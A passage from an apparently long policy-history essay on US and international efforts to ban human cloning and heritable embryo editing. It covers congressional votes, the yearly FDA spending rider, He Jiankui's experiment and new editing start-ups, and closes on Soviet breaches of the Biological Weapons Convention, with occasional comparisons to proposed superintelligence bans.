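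The research camp crossed ideological lines too. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a conservative, and former senator Connie Mack, whose experience with cancer had changed his mind, were both Republicans who opposed abortion but came to support the research. Mack argued that it did not create an embryo in the usual sense, because no sperm had fertilized the egg and no one would put it in a uterus. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno later called the two camps "bioconservatives" and "bioprogressives", according to a review in Reason (2012).

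### Two votes in one afternoon

The broad bill came from Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who opposed abortion. Under it, anyone who created a cloned human embryo would have faced up to ten years in prison, and a civil penalty of at least $1 million if they profited from it. The bill would also have banned importing any product derived from a cloned embryo. John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, objected that the import ban would keep Americans from using a foreign cancer drug if cloning had played any part in its discovery.

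The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 18 to 11 in a strict party-line vote on 24 July 2001, according to National Journal's *Divided Committee OKs Ban on Human Cloning* (2001). The full House debated it a week later.

Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, offered a substitute that would have made it a crime to use cloning to start a pregnancy, with the same maximum prison sentence. Scientists who cloned embryos for research would have had to register with the government and sign a promise not to implant them. The substitute would have overridden any stricter state laws passed later. It was in effect a moratorium, because it would have expired after ten years.

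Much of the debate (Congressional Record, 2001) was about whether anyone could enforce a narrow ban. James Sensenbrenner, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, somebody would put one in a woman's uterus, and the government could then do nothing. The columnist Charles Krauthammer asked whether officials would force her to have an abortion. David Price, a North Carolina Democrat, replied that if the government couldn't police a medical procedure on a woman, it would have even more trouble policing one in a petri dish in a private laboratory. Both arguments have some force, because a ban on all cloned embryos lets inspectors act before a pregnancy begins but requires them to search many more places.

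The House rejected the substitute and then passed the Weldon–Stupak bill.

| Vote on 31 July 2001 (for–against) | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood–Deutsch substitute (narrow ban) | 25–194 | 153–53 | 0–2 | 178–249 |
| Weldon–Stupak bill (broad ban) | 200–19 | 63–143 | 2–0 | 265–162 |

The broad ban had cross-party support. Of the 206 Democrats who voted, 63 (31 percent) went against their party's majority to support it, while 19 of 219 Republicans (9 percent) went against theirs to oppose it. The Democratic figure is more than four times the 2025 rate, when the average House Democrat crossed over 7 percent of the time, although the parties were less disciplined in 2001.

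The coalition was much less cross-ideological than it was bipartisan. The Center for Genetics and Society found that most of the 63 Democrats who voted for the bill came from conservative districts in the South and West or from blue-collar districts in the North and East. Only 12 were liberals, of whom eight had perfect voting records on abortion rights. Norsigian, Rifkin and their colleagues may have helped win some of those 12 votes, but the bill would still have passed by 253 to 174 if all 12 had voted no.

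A few members cast votes that neither their party nor their position on abortion explains. David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, told the House that he strongly supported abortion rights and stem cell research, but he voted for the broad ban because he doubted people were wise enough to use the technology. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, said that "there is no woman" in a debate about laboratory embryos, so women's rights were not at stake, and he attacked the narrow bill for licensing corporations to manufacture human life. The two independents were Virgil Goode, a conservative from Virginia, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont who proposed a ban on superintelligence 25 years later.

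The roll calls also show how members ranked the alternatives. The narrow ban had already lost when they voted on the broad one, so they were choosing between a broad ban and no law. Of the 178 members who had just supported the narrow ban, 158 voted against the broad one and 20 voted for it. Almost nine in ten of them chose no law over a law that also prohibited research cloning. Some may have done so because they expected the Senate to kill the bill regardless of how they voted.

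Four members voted against both versions. One was Ron Paul, a Texas Republican and obstetrician who opposed abortion but thought the federal government should leave the matter to the states. Another was William Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, who complained that the committee had prepared by holding one hearing with four witnesses.

Greenwood told his colleagues that months earlier he had urged House leaders to bring up a bill on the one thing everybody agreed about, banning reproductive cloning. He said "we will have done nothing" because he expected the Senate to ignore the broad ban, which would leave reproductive cloning legal.

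### The Senate stalls

The Senate took little interest until 25 November 2001, when Advanced Cell Technology, a small company, announced that it had made some progress in cloning a human embryo for its stem cells. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, tried to add a six-month moratorium on all human cloning to a bill about railroad workers' pensions. The amendment would also have allowed oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, and the Senate voted 94 to 1 against forcing a vote on it, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, promised a separate cloning debate in the spring.

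The Senate had two bills before it, each with sponsors from both parties. Brownback and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat who supported abortion rights, sponsored a copy of the House bill. Arlen Specter and Hatch, both Republicans, joined Feinstein and Kennedy in sponsoring the other, which banned reproductive cloning and applied the federal rules on human experiments to research cloning.

In April 2002 the contest was too close to call, with about 20 senators undeclared, according to BioCentury's *Counting Senate votes on cloning* (2002). The research camp then gained ground. Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover* describes how its lobbyists placed more than 30 opinion pieces in newspapers, brought in the actors Michael J. Fox and Christopher Reeve, and paid for television advertisements in Utah that helped reassure Hatch. They also replaced the word "cloning" with "nuclear transplantation".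 David Prentice, a biologist advising the other side, admitted that the research camp had done a better job. Daschle, who in 2001 had been "uncomfortable with even cloning for research purposes", now thought the government should help pay for it.

By June an activist against cloning counted 42 senators for the Brownback–Landrieu bill. Daschle, who supported the alternative and so had reason to be optimistic, claimed nearly 60 votes for it. The New York Times still considered the Senate about evenly divided, with roughly a dozen members undecided. By any of these counts, neither bill was certain to get 60 votes.

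Daschle offered a vote on each bill, with Brownback's first, but Brownback refused. He feared that if his bill failed, some of its supporters would vote for the other one to pass at least some restriction, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. Talks ended on 12 June without a vote on either bill.

Russo reported in *Cloning steps sideways* that Brownback then considered asking for a two-year moratorium. This was much closer to what Norsigian and the environmental groups had wanted from the start, but by then the research camp had gained strength. Kennedy said in the Congressional Record's *Cloning* (2002) that a majority of senators opposed even a temporary ban on the research, although he thought every one of them would agree to outlaw cloning a child. Brownback also tried to prohibit patents on cloned embryos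 by amending a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 for a motion that blocked the amendment.

The President's Council on Bioethics had the same disagreement. In July 2002 it unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning, but split 10 to 7 over whether to impose a four-year moratorium on research cloning or allow it under regulation.

In February 2003 the House passed the broad ban again, by 241 to 155, after rejecting the narrow one by 174 to 231. After nineteen months of argument, the broad ban's share of the House vote had barely changed, slipping from 62 to 61 percent. The Senate again held no vote.

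### How everyone can want a ban and get none

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a Senate of 100 members could pass a broad ban on all human cloning, a narrow ban on reproductive cloning, or no law. Its members fall into three groups.

| Group | Senators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo protectors | 42 | Broad ban | No law | Narrow ban |
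| Research defenders | 42 | Narrow ban | No law | Broad ban |
| Flexible opponents of cloning | 16 | Either ban | The other ban | No law |

A ban on cloned babies is the first choice of all 100 senators. The broad ban gets 58 votes from the embryo protectors and the flexible senators, and the narrow ban gets 58 from the research defenders and the flexible senators. Either ban has a simple majority but is two votes short of the 60 needed, so no law passes, even though that is no senator's first choice.

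The order of voting matters because a few people in each large group may be less committed than the rest. If the broad ban fails first and two embryo protectors then decide they prefer a narrow ban to none, the narrow ban reaches 60 votes and passes. Two wavering research defenders could likewise pass the broad ban if the narrow one fails first. The side whose bill comes last therefore has an advantage, and its opponents have good reason to prevent any vote. This is essentially why Brownback turned down Daschle's offer.

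Research defenders had a clear reason to prefer no law to a broad ban, which would have sent scientists to prison for work that was legal. Embryo protectors preferred no law to a narrow ban, even though research cloning was already legal and a narrow ban would have stopped cloned births without leaving embryos less protected. They gave several reasons for opposing it. Joe Pitts, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that Congress would be explicitly approving the creation of cloned embryos for the first time and requiring scientists to kill them. The narrow ban, the Greenwood–Deutsch bill, would also have stopped states from passing broader bans.

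Supporters of the broad bill probably also had a tactical reason to oppose a separate ban on cloned babies. The public's horror of cloned babies was their best argument, and once Congress had banned those separately, they would have had to win a vote on embryo research alone. Kennedy accused them of using the general opposition to human cloning to advance "a more sweeping agenda".

The 2001 votes can't confirm this ranking, because members who rejected the narrow ban knew they could vote for the broad one a few minutes later. A better test came in June 2007, when Democrats controlled the House and brought up a narrow ban on its own. It failed 204 to 213, with most Republicans opposed. This vote isn't conclusive either, because the House considered the bill under a fast procedure that allowed no amendments, and some opponents may have voted no because they wanted a chance to offer the broad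 version.

The model also depends on how bad each side thinks it would be to have no law. Few members believed that anyone was about to produce a cloned baby, so both sides could wait for a better bill. If a birth had been months away, more of them might have accepted a compromise. The laser negotiators, by contrast, had been under time pressure.

This is awkward for Max Tegmark's view that people can agree to prohibit something first and leave experts to settle the details. The agreement on cloned babies was about as wide as agreements in American politics ever get, and it didn't produce a compromise on the details, because the most committed people on each side thought the wrong details were worse than no law. But cloning was an unusually hard case. The details involved the status of the embryo, on which the parties had been fighting since the 1970s, and the Center for Genetics and Society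 names abortion politics, along with the strength of the biotechnology lobby, as the main reason the United States failed where other countries succeeded. (The Center is not neutral. Its founders wanted a middle position of their own, with a reproductive ban and at least a moratorium on research.)

### Places that did act

More than a dozen American states passed laws on human cloning, usually because one camp was strong enough to win without the other. California banned reproductive cloning for five years in 1997, and later made the ban permanent while protecting research. Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey also banned only reproductive cloning. Michigan banned both reproductive and research cloning in 1998, and Arkansas, North Dakota and South Dakota followed. Iowa banned both in 2002, then legalized research cloning in 2007 after Democrats took control of the legislature.

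Britain had already decided to allow research cloning under licence when it passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001. A 1990 law had set up a regulator for embryo research, and in January 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes to include studying treatments for serious disease. An anti-abortion group, the ProLife Alliance, then argued in court that the 1990 law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilization. The High Court agreed on 15 November. The ruling left Britain with no law against cloning a baby. The government responded with a short bill, which became law 19 days after the ruling and made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo not created by fertilization.

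A lawsuit by opponents of research cloning led directly to a ban that did not cover research cloning. The British government had a large majority in the House of Commons, and its opponents had nothing like the filibuster to help them hold out for a broader bill. The court had also made having no law look much more dangerous than it had a week earlier.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, used vague wording to get agreement. Its 1998 protocol prohibits any attempt to create "a human being genetically identical to another human being", but lets each country decide what counts as a human being. A government that believed human life begins with the embryo could read it as a broad ban. The Netherlands said when it signed that it took "human being" to mean a person who had been born. The protocol took effect in 2001 for the countries that had ratified it. Britain and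 Germany stayed out, because Britain thought the parent convention was too strict on embryo research and Germany thought it was too lax.

The closest parallel to what happened in Congress was at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and ZNetwork noted during the talks that no country objected to that aim. But Costa Rica, with American support, wanted the treaty to cover research cloning too, while Belgium led a group that wanted to let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter.

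Governments eventually gave up on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A country that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can read that as permission to continue. The declaration isn't binding, and Britain, which voted against it, said its policy would not change. The Council of Europe had used similar ambiguity to get a binding protocol, but it had needed agreement only from the countries that chose to join.

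### What restrains reproductive cloning in the United States

With no federal statute, someone who wanted to clone a baby in the United States would face several weaker obstacles. Clinton's order and the Dickey-Wicker Amendment would stop them from using federal money, and in some states they would be committing a crime. They also could not patent the result. In 2004, Weldon attached a version of Brownback's patent idea to a spending bill, barring patents on human organisms, and a 2011 law made the ban permanent.

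The FDA is the main federal obstacle for a private clinic. It says that cloning a person would be a medical experiment requiring its permission to begin, and that it would refuse on safety grounds. Sensenbrenner warned in 2001 that this authority was unclear and untested in court. The agency can also consider only whether a procedure is safe and effective, not whether it is ethical.

The dispute that blocked a statute has since lost much of its importance. In 2007 teams in Japan and Wisconsin turned ordinary human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or an embryo. This gave scientists another way to grow tissue that matched a patient, and many of them lost interest in research cloning. On the value view, a ban should then have become easier to pass. Perhaps it did, but nobody had much reason to push for one. If reproductive cloning ever became reasonably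 safe, the FDA would lose its main ground for refusing an application, and most states have no statute that would ban it instead.

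## How a yearly spending clause blocks germline editing in the United States

Congress has never passed a law against cloning babies, but since December 2015 two sentences in a spending bill have kept anyone from lawfully starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo in the United States. The bill funds farm programmes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The clause is a rider, so it lapses unless Congress renews it each year, and it doesn't mention babies or pregnancy. For most of its life, nobody was close to editing embryos safely, so Congress gave up little by keeping it. By 2025, companies were raising tens of millions of dollars to develop the technique, so the clause is now a better test of whether a weak restriction can last.

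### How the clause works

The FDA treats an edited embryo meant for a pregnancy as a biological product, the legal category that includes vaccines and gene therapies. Nobody may distribute such a product without approval, but a developer can't win approval without testing it on people. Drug law therefore provides an exemption for trials. The developer, or sponsor, sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which describes the product, the evidence so far and the planned trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the exemption takes effect and the trial may begin.

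A clause that only stopped officials from reading applications could have backfired, because a trial can go ahead if the agency doesn't object. *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) quoted the clause as barring the agency from spending money to "review or approve" an application. If the clause had said only that, a sponsor could have filed, waited 30 days and argued that the trial could start.

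The text in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, which President Trump signed on 12 November 2025, leaves no such gap. Under Section 734, the FDA may not "acknowledge receipt" of an application for research on a human embryo "intentionally created or modified" to carry an inheritable genetic change. The section also treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start and the exemption can't take effect.

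The clause blocks the trial indirectly. Permanent drug law already makes it illegal to run one without an exemption, and the clause removes the only way to get an exemption, even for a clinic that uses only private money. This arrangement relies on the FDA's authority over embryos, which no court has tested, just as none has tested its authority over cloning.

Because the clause says "intentionally," it doesn't cover ordinary medicine, such as a cancer drug that happens to alter a patient's sperm. The word "created" extends the clause to embryos made from edited sperm or eggs. Laboratory research on embryos that will never enter a womb is outside the clause, because scientists don't need the FDA's permission to do it and, as FDA Law Blog points out, it doesn't typically involve an application.

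If the clause lapsed, a sponsor could have the FDA review its application, but the agency could still refuse on safety grounds, so edited babies would not immediately become legal. According to Scientific American, scientists and ethicists who wanted to drop the clause made this argument and said the FDA should review embryo editing like any other new therapy. As with cloning, though, the FDA can't refuse on ethical grounds, so once the technique became safe enough, its reviewers couldn't consider whether people should edit their descendants.

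### One congressman's clause

Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican who opposes abortion, introduced the clause in 2015. He chaired the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget, so he could put the clause in the first draft.

That April, Chinese scientists had reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. In May, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, called editing the germline for clinical use "a line that should not be crossed at this time". The House bill followed on 17 June. According to *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015), the bill would also have made the FDA set up a committee, including religious experts, to review a forthcoming report on embryos with three genetic parents.

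On 18 December of that year, Congress passed the clause in a government-wide spending bill of about 2,000 pages. The House approved the bill by 316 to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, and Obama signed it the same day. We can infer almost nothing from these votes about members' views on embryo editing, because the clause was such a small part of the bill. Nita Lowey, a senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, later complained that there had been no debate.

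Anti-abortion groups did notice the clause. David Prentice, who had advised the opponents of research cloning in 2002, was by then vice president of the Charlotte Lozier Institute. He called the clause "modest but meaningful protection" and the only new anti-abortion item in the bill. He thought it filled a gap left by the Dickey-Wicker Amendment because it also affected private sponsors.

One well-placed congressman, not a broad coalition, brought about this restriction, at a time when hardly anyone with influence wanted edited babies. Two weeks before Obama signed it, the organizers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus". The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence set two very similar conditions ten years later.

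### Mitochondrial replacement

The clause also blocks a procedure that doesn't edit any gene. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Mutations in these genes can cause fatal diseases. To prevent these diseases, a doctor can move the nucleus from the mother's egg into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, before or just after fertilization. The child has DNA from three people, although the donor contributes well under 1 percent of it. A daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, which makes the change heritable.

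Advisory Board (2019) described the clause as a ban on both gene-edited embryos and "three-parent" fertilization. The House's interest in the three-parent report suggests that the drafters meant to cover both. But the clause doesn't mention mitochondria, so a member of Congress could easily have read it without realizing that it covered three-parent fertilization.

The FDA had commissioned that report, and the experts finished it in February 2016, less than two months after the clause became law. They concluded that cautious trials would be ethical if doctors at first transferred only male embryos. Men don't pass on their mitochondria, so such a trial would arguably involve no heritable change. The FDA nevertheless said the clause prevented this research in the United States.

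Britain legalized the procedure in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births by July 2025. Australia legalized it in 2022. American families affected by these diseases have gone without it, even though it has little to do with designer babies. Dean Ball expects a similar problem with any legal definition of superintelligence. Congress has had more than ten chances to narrow the wording of the spending clause and hasn't done so.

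### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child from his experiment was born in 2019. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and he used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5. That gene codes for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

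The children didn't need the edit, because clinics can already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by washing the sperm. At most, the edit could give them some protection against catching the virus later in life. In one twin, it seems to have changed only one of the gene's two copies, which would probably leave her susceptible.

Scientists condemned the experiment both because the technology was too new and because the change amounted to enhancement (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). Kiran Musunuru, an expert on gene editing, called the affair "the biggest medical story of the century so far" (Science History Institute, 2025, *The CRISPR Babies*). A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. In January 2026 he claimed that all three children were healthy, but nobody has independently examined them (Zimmer, 2026).

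Later research gave more reason for caution. In 2020 Dieter Egli of Columbia University and his colleagues tested CRISPR on embryos made with sperm from men who had a mutation that causes blindness. The embryos often failed to repair the cut CRISPR made, and some cells lost much or all of the chromosome.

### Scientists argue over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited eggs, sperm or embryos. The group included Eric Lander, who led the Broad Institute, and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Under their plan, governments would promise to allow no such pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, assessed the case openly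 and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, supported the proposal. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for their work on CRISPR, didn't sign it. She wanted strict regulation instead, and by November she was arguing that moratoriums were no longer strong enough. David Baltimore, who had chaired the main international summits, avoided the word "moratorium" to keep the rules flexible. Other critics, including the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, preferred to specify the evidence a responsible researcher would need before a first trial.

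Almost everyone in this debate opposed creating a gene-edited baby in 2019. They disagreed about how to prevent it and who should decide when to allow it. A moratorium makes the prohibition clear and puts the burden on those who want to end it, whereas published standards show researchers what they would have to do to end it. Neither would necessarily have stopped He Jiankui, who had gone ahead despite an international statement against doing so.

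Not all the scientists who wanted a pause were natural supporters of Aderholt's clause, either. The *Nature* plan had conditions for ending the restriction, but the clause has none, so it works like a ban if Congress keeps renewing it.

### Twelve days in 2019

Democrats won control of the House in November 2018, and Sanford Bishop of Georgia became chairman of the subcommittee that Aderholt had once led. Aderholt had inserted the clause by controlling the first draft of the spending bill, and Bishop removed it the same way. The subcommittee approved Bishop's draft on 23 May 2019.

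Left-wing opponents of embryo editing objected at once. Marcy Darnovsky, who ran the Center for Genetics and Society, argued in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (2019) that the clause had brought US policy closer to that of most other countries. Her center had taken a middle position on cloning, and she was now defending a clause written by an opponent of abortion.

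Aderholt moved to restore the clause when the full Appropriations Committee met on 4 June. He said embryo editing had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Jeff Fortenberry, a fellow Republican, had an 18-year-old daughter who had needed 12 operations for heart defects. He credited medical progress for her survival, but said this progress came from combining innovation with ethics. He warned against leaving decisions to "maverick bioengineers".

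Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat and breast cancer survivor, argued the other side. She carries a mutation that raises the risk of cancer and may have passed it on to her children. She hoped that research would one day let them remove it from the family for good, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Clinics can already help such families without editing. If a parent has one copy of the mutation, each embryo has an even chance of not inheriting it, so a clinic can test several and transfer one without it.

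Lowey, who by then chaired the committee, called the clause a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases. She said the committees responsible for health policy should have dealt with the issue. But she and Bishop accepted Aderholt's amendment. Bishop said he had been torn, but after hearing from colleagues he saw the clause as a safeguard until those committees acted. The committees have not produced a law in the seven years since.

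The committee restored the clause by voice vote, so there is no list of who supported it. Catholic News Agency reported "near unanimous consent", and the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* described a bipartisan agreement. At the same meeting, the committee approved the whole spending bill by 29 to 21, along party lines. Members who disagreed about the budget still let this clause through, which is some evidence of cross-party support. It is weaker evidence that they cared about germline editing, because six months after He's announcement, dropping the clause would have been hard to explain to voters, and keeping it offended no powerful group.

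In July 2019 Senators Dianne Feinstein, Marco Rubio and Jack Reed introduced a resolution that opposed, for now, using edited embryos to start pregnancies and called for international ethical standards. Feinstein, who had sponsored the narrow cloning ban, and Reed were Democrats, while Rubio was a Republican who opposed abortion. The resolution would have had no legal force, and the Senate never voted on it. Still, it is better evidence of a willing cross-party alliance than the spending votes, because each sponsor chose to sign it.

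### Allies with different reasons

Many religious conservatives think an embryo has the moral status of a person, so they object to experiments that create embryos and discard most of them. The policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention still included the clause in its list of spending bill provisions for fiscal 2025 (ERLC, 2024). Left-wing critics worry more about inequality and a commercial revival of eugenics, in which wealthy parents buy advantages for their children.

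Some disability scholars, including Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, share the worry about eugenics and also object that a market in embryo editing would treat disability as a defect to eliminate and put pressure on parents who declined to edit. Garland-Thomson calls such a market "velvet eugenics" because it would remove disabled people through parents' choices rather than state coercion. But disability organizations don't seem to have played a visible part in writing or restoring the clause, so these objections help explain the breadth of opposition to embryo editing more than they explain the votes.

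The coalition's members therefore agree across ideological lines, but they have rarely needed to campaign together and have not had to negotiate a text. In the cloning debate, anti-abortion groups preferred no law to one that banned only cloned pregnancies and left research alone. They welcomed Aderholt's clause even though it also leaves private research alone.

Both sides most likely accepted the clause because it does not address research. Anti-abortion members had considered the narrow cloning bill an endorsement of destroying embryos, but they could vote for Section 734 without endorsing anything about laboratory embryos. Scientists could tolerate it because their experiments remained legal. The yearly form probably also helped, because neither side had to treat the clause as final.

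### Laws in other countries

The oldest international prohibition is in the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights that opened for signature in 1997. Under Article 13, a doctor may alter a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of descendants. As with the blinding laser protocol, causing the prohibited result as a side effect doesn't break the rule. About 30 countries have ratified the treaty. Britain and Germany have not, but their national laws prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

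When He Jiankui carried out his experiment, China prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos only through ministry rules. Those rules had no specific criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, now makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence is three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. China therefore strengthened its law after the scandal, while the US Congress restored its existing spending clause, which is a weaker form of restriction.

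The most thorough count, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2020), covered 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of those, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Two of the four researchers worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the practice. The count includes guidelines and treaties as well as statutes, so it is a better measure of how widely governments disapprove than of how many could prosecute someone.

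### Companies and investors arrive

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the industry group Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, the three groups cited safety, the lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks.

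The biotechnology industry was one of the main obstacles to a broad ban on cloning, but much of the established industry supported restricting germline editing. Its companies edit the cells of existing patients, so they lose little if nobody edits embryos, and a scandal over damaged babies could hurt their business. This fits the value view fairly well, since the companies with the most expertise had little use for the prohibited technique.

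New companies wanted to use germline editing. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a start-up called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, to correct disease mutations in embryos. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Fortune (2025) reported that she planned to test the technique on monkeys before moving to human embryos, subject to regulatory approval. But Wired's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that the company lasted only about four months, and Tie returned the investors' money. She had fallen out with her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, over where to operate. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, closed in late 2025 when it couldn't raise more money.

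Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised about $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. Katherine Long, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told KQED that Preventive's executives had said privately they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Publicly, the company says it will first establish whether editing can be safe and will not lower its standards to move faster.

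In March 2026 Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York. Undark (2026) described a spring 2026 conference at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, as another sign of an accelerating commercial push.

Nucleus Genomics has the most developed business, selling embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics. The screening tests for more than 30 diseases and traits, including eye colour, IQ and baldness. Nucleus is paying for germline editing research at Columbia University and hopes eventually to sell editing to its customers, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

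Supporters also make an economic case. Editing a patient's own cells can cost $2 million or more, while the start-ups suggest that editing an embryo might eventually cost about $5,000. The comparison is somewhat misleading because most couples at risk could use screening instead. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, for example, on average three-quarters of their embryos should be free of the disease. Editing helps only when screening finds no healthy embryo, which is certain if both parents have the disease. Such couples are rare, so a company that wanted a large market would probably have to sell enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, suspects that enhancement is often the real aim.

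The technique is still improving. In a 2026 preprint, scientists corrected harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with relatively high efficiency, using base editing, which swaps one DNA letter for another without cutting both strands. Nathan Treff, a co-author who works for Nucleus, said in an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society that the biggest success was that the embryos did not end up with the wrong number of chromosomes. Chromosome errors of this kind were one of the main dangers of the older method. Even so, the scientists called clinical use "premature". A columnist whose article the center also republished had begun to hear from scientists who favoured looser rules but were still too timid to say so publicly.

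Investors have been more hesitant than the headlines suggest. Hysolli says regulatory uncertainty may discourage them, and Chase Denecke, the founder of Bootstrap Bio, says few venture capitalists understand the technology or how it would make money. Denecke expects the first customers to travel to countries with loose rules on fertility treatment. If he is right, the American restriction mainly gives these companies a reason to go elsewhere.

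### Where the clause stands in December 2026

When Tie announced her first company, some observers told NPR that the rules might loosen under President Trump because he favoured deregulation and fertility treatment. They haven't. The administration can't waive the clause by itself, and Trump signed a spending law in November 2025 that included it. That law ended a 43-day government shutdown and passed the Senate by 60 to 40 and the House by 222 to 209. Embryo editing was not an issue in either vote. The clause is between a section on loans to poor counties and one on food safety rules for wine grapes and hops.

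Another section of the same law bars agencies from spending its money after the fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026, unless Congress expressly allows it. A stopgap now funds the government until 11 December. The Senate approved it in August and the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. The stopgap continues the old funding under the old conditions, so the clause is still in force.

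The U.S. House of Representatives has approved identical wording for fiscal 2027, again as Section 734. The House passed the whole bill 213 to 210 on 4 June 2026, and the bill reached the Senate four days later, according to LegiScan's *US HB8646* (2026).

The clause has covered eleven full fiscal years under three presidents. Congress renewed it twice in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, and again in 2025, when Republicans did. The 2019 voice vote seems to be the only vote that a full committee or either chamber has taken on the clause alone.

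The clause survives partly out of habit. Appropriators usually start from the previous year's text, so anyone who wants the clause removed has to take it out and defend the change. It has also faced little organized opposition. Thirty million dollars is a modest sum in biotechnology, and no company has yet said it is ready to begin a trial. The clause has outlasted several changes of party control, but it has not yet faced opposition from a rich industry or from a large group of patients for whom a working treatment exists.

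## Whether the bans were obeyed

The Biological Weapons Convention had the widest support of the four restrictions, but the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that had to ratify it, violated it on an enormous scale. The restrictions on blinding lasers and cloning have been obeyed much better. However, hardly anyone has had a strong reason to break them, so it is hard to tell how much of that restraint they caused.

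### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It was starting a massive expansion of this work when it signed the Convention in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. In April 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. The military also had its own laboratories.

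Fred Iklé told the Senate that verification was less important because germ weapons had dubious military use. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons program, was then eight months old. By the American reasoning, the Soviet Union also had little need for germ weapons because it had thousands of nuclear warheads, but Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. This is a problem for the value view, because a weapon that one government considers nearly worthless may be very attractive to its rival.

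Suspicion may have contributed to the Soviet violations. Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that American intelligence spread false stories about a secret American programme after 1969, and that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they believed them, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). If so, the lack of inspections not only hid Soviet cheating from the Americans but also kept the Soviets from confirming that the Americans were complying.

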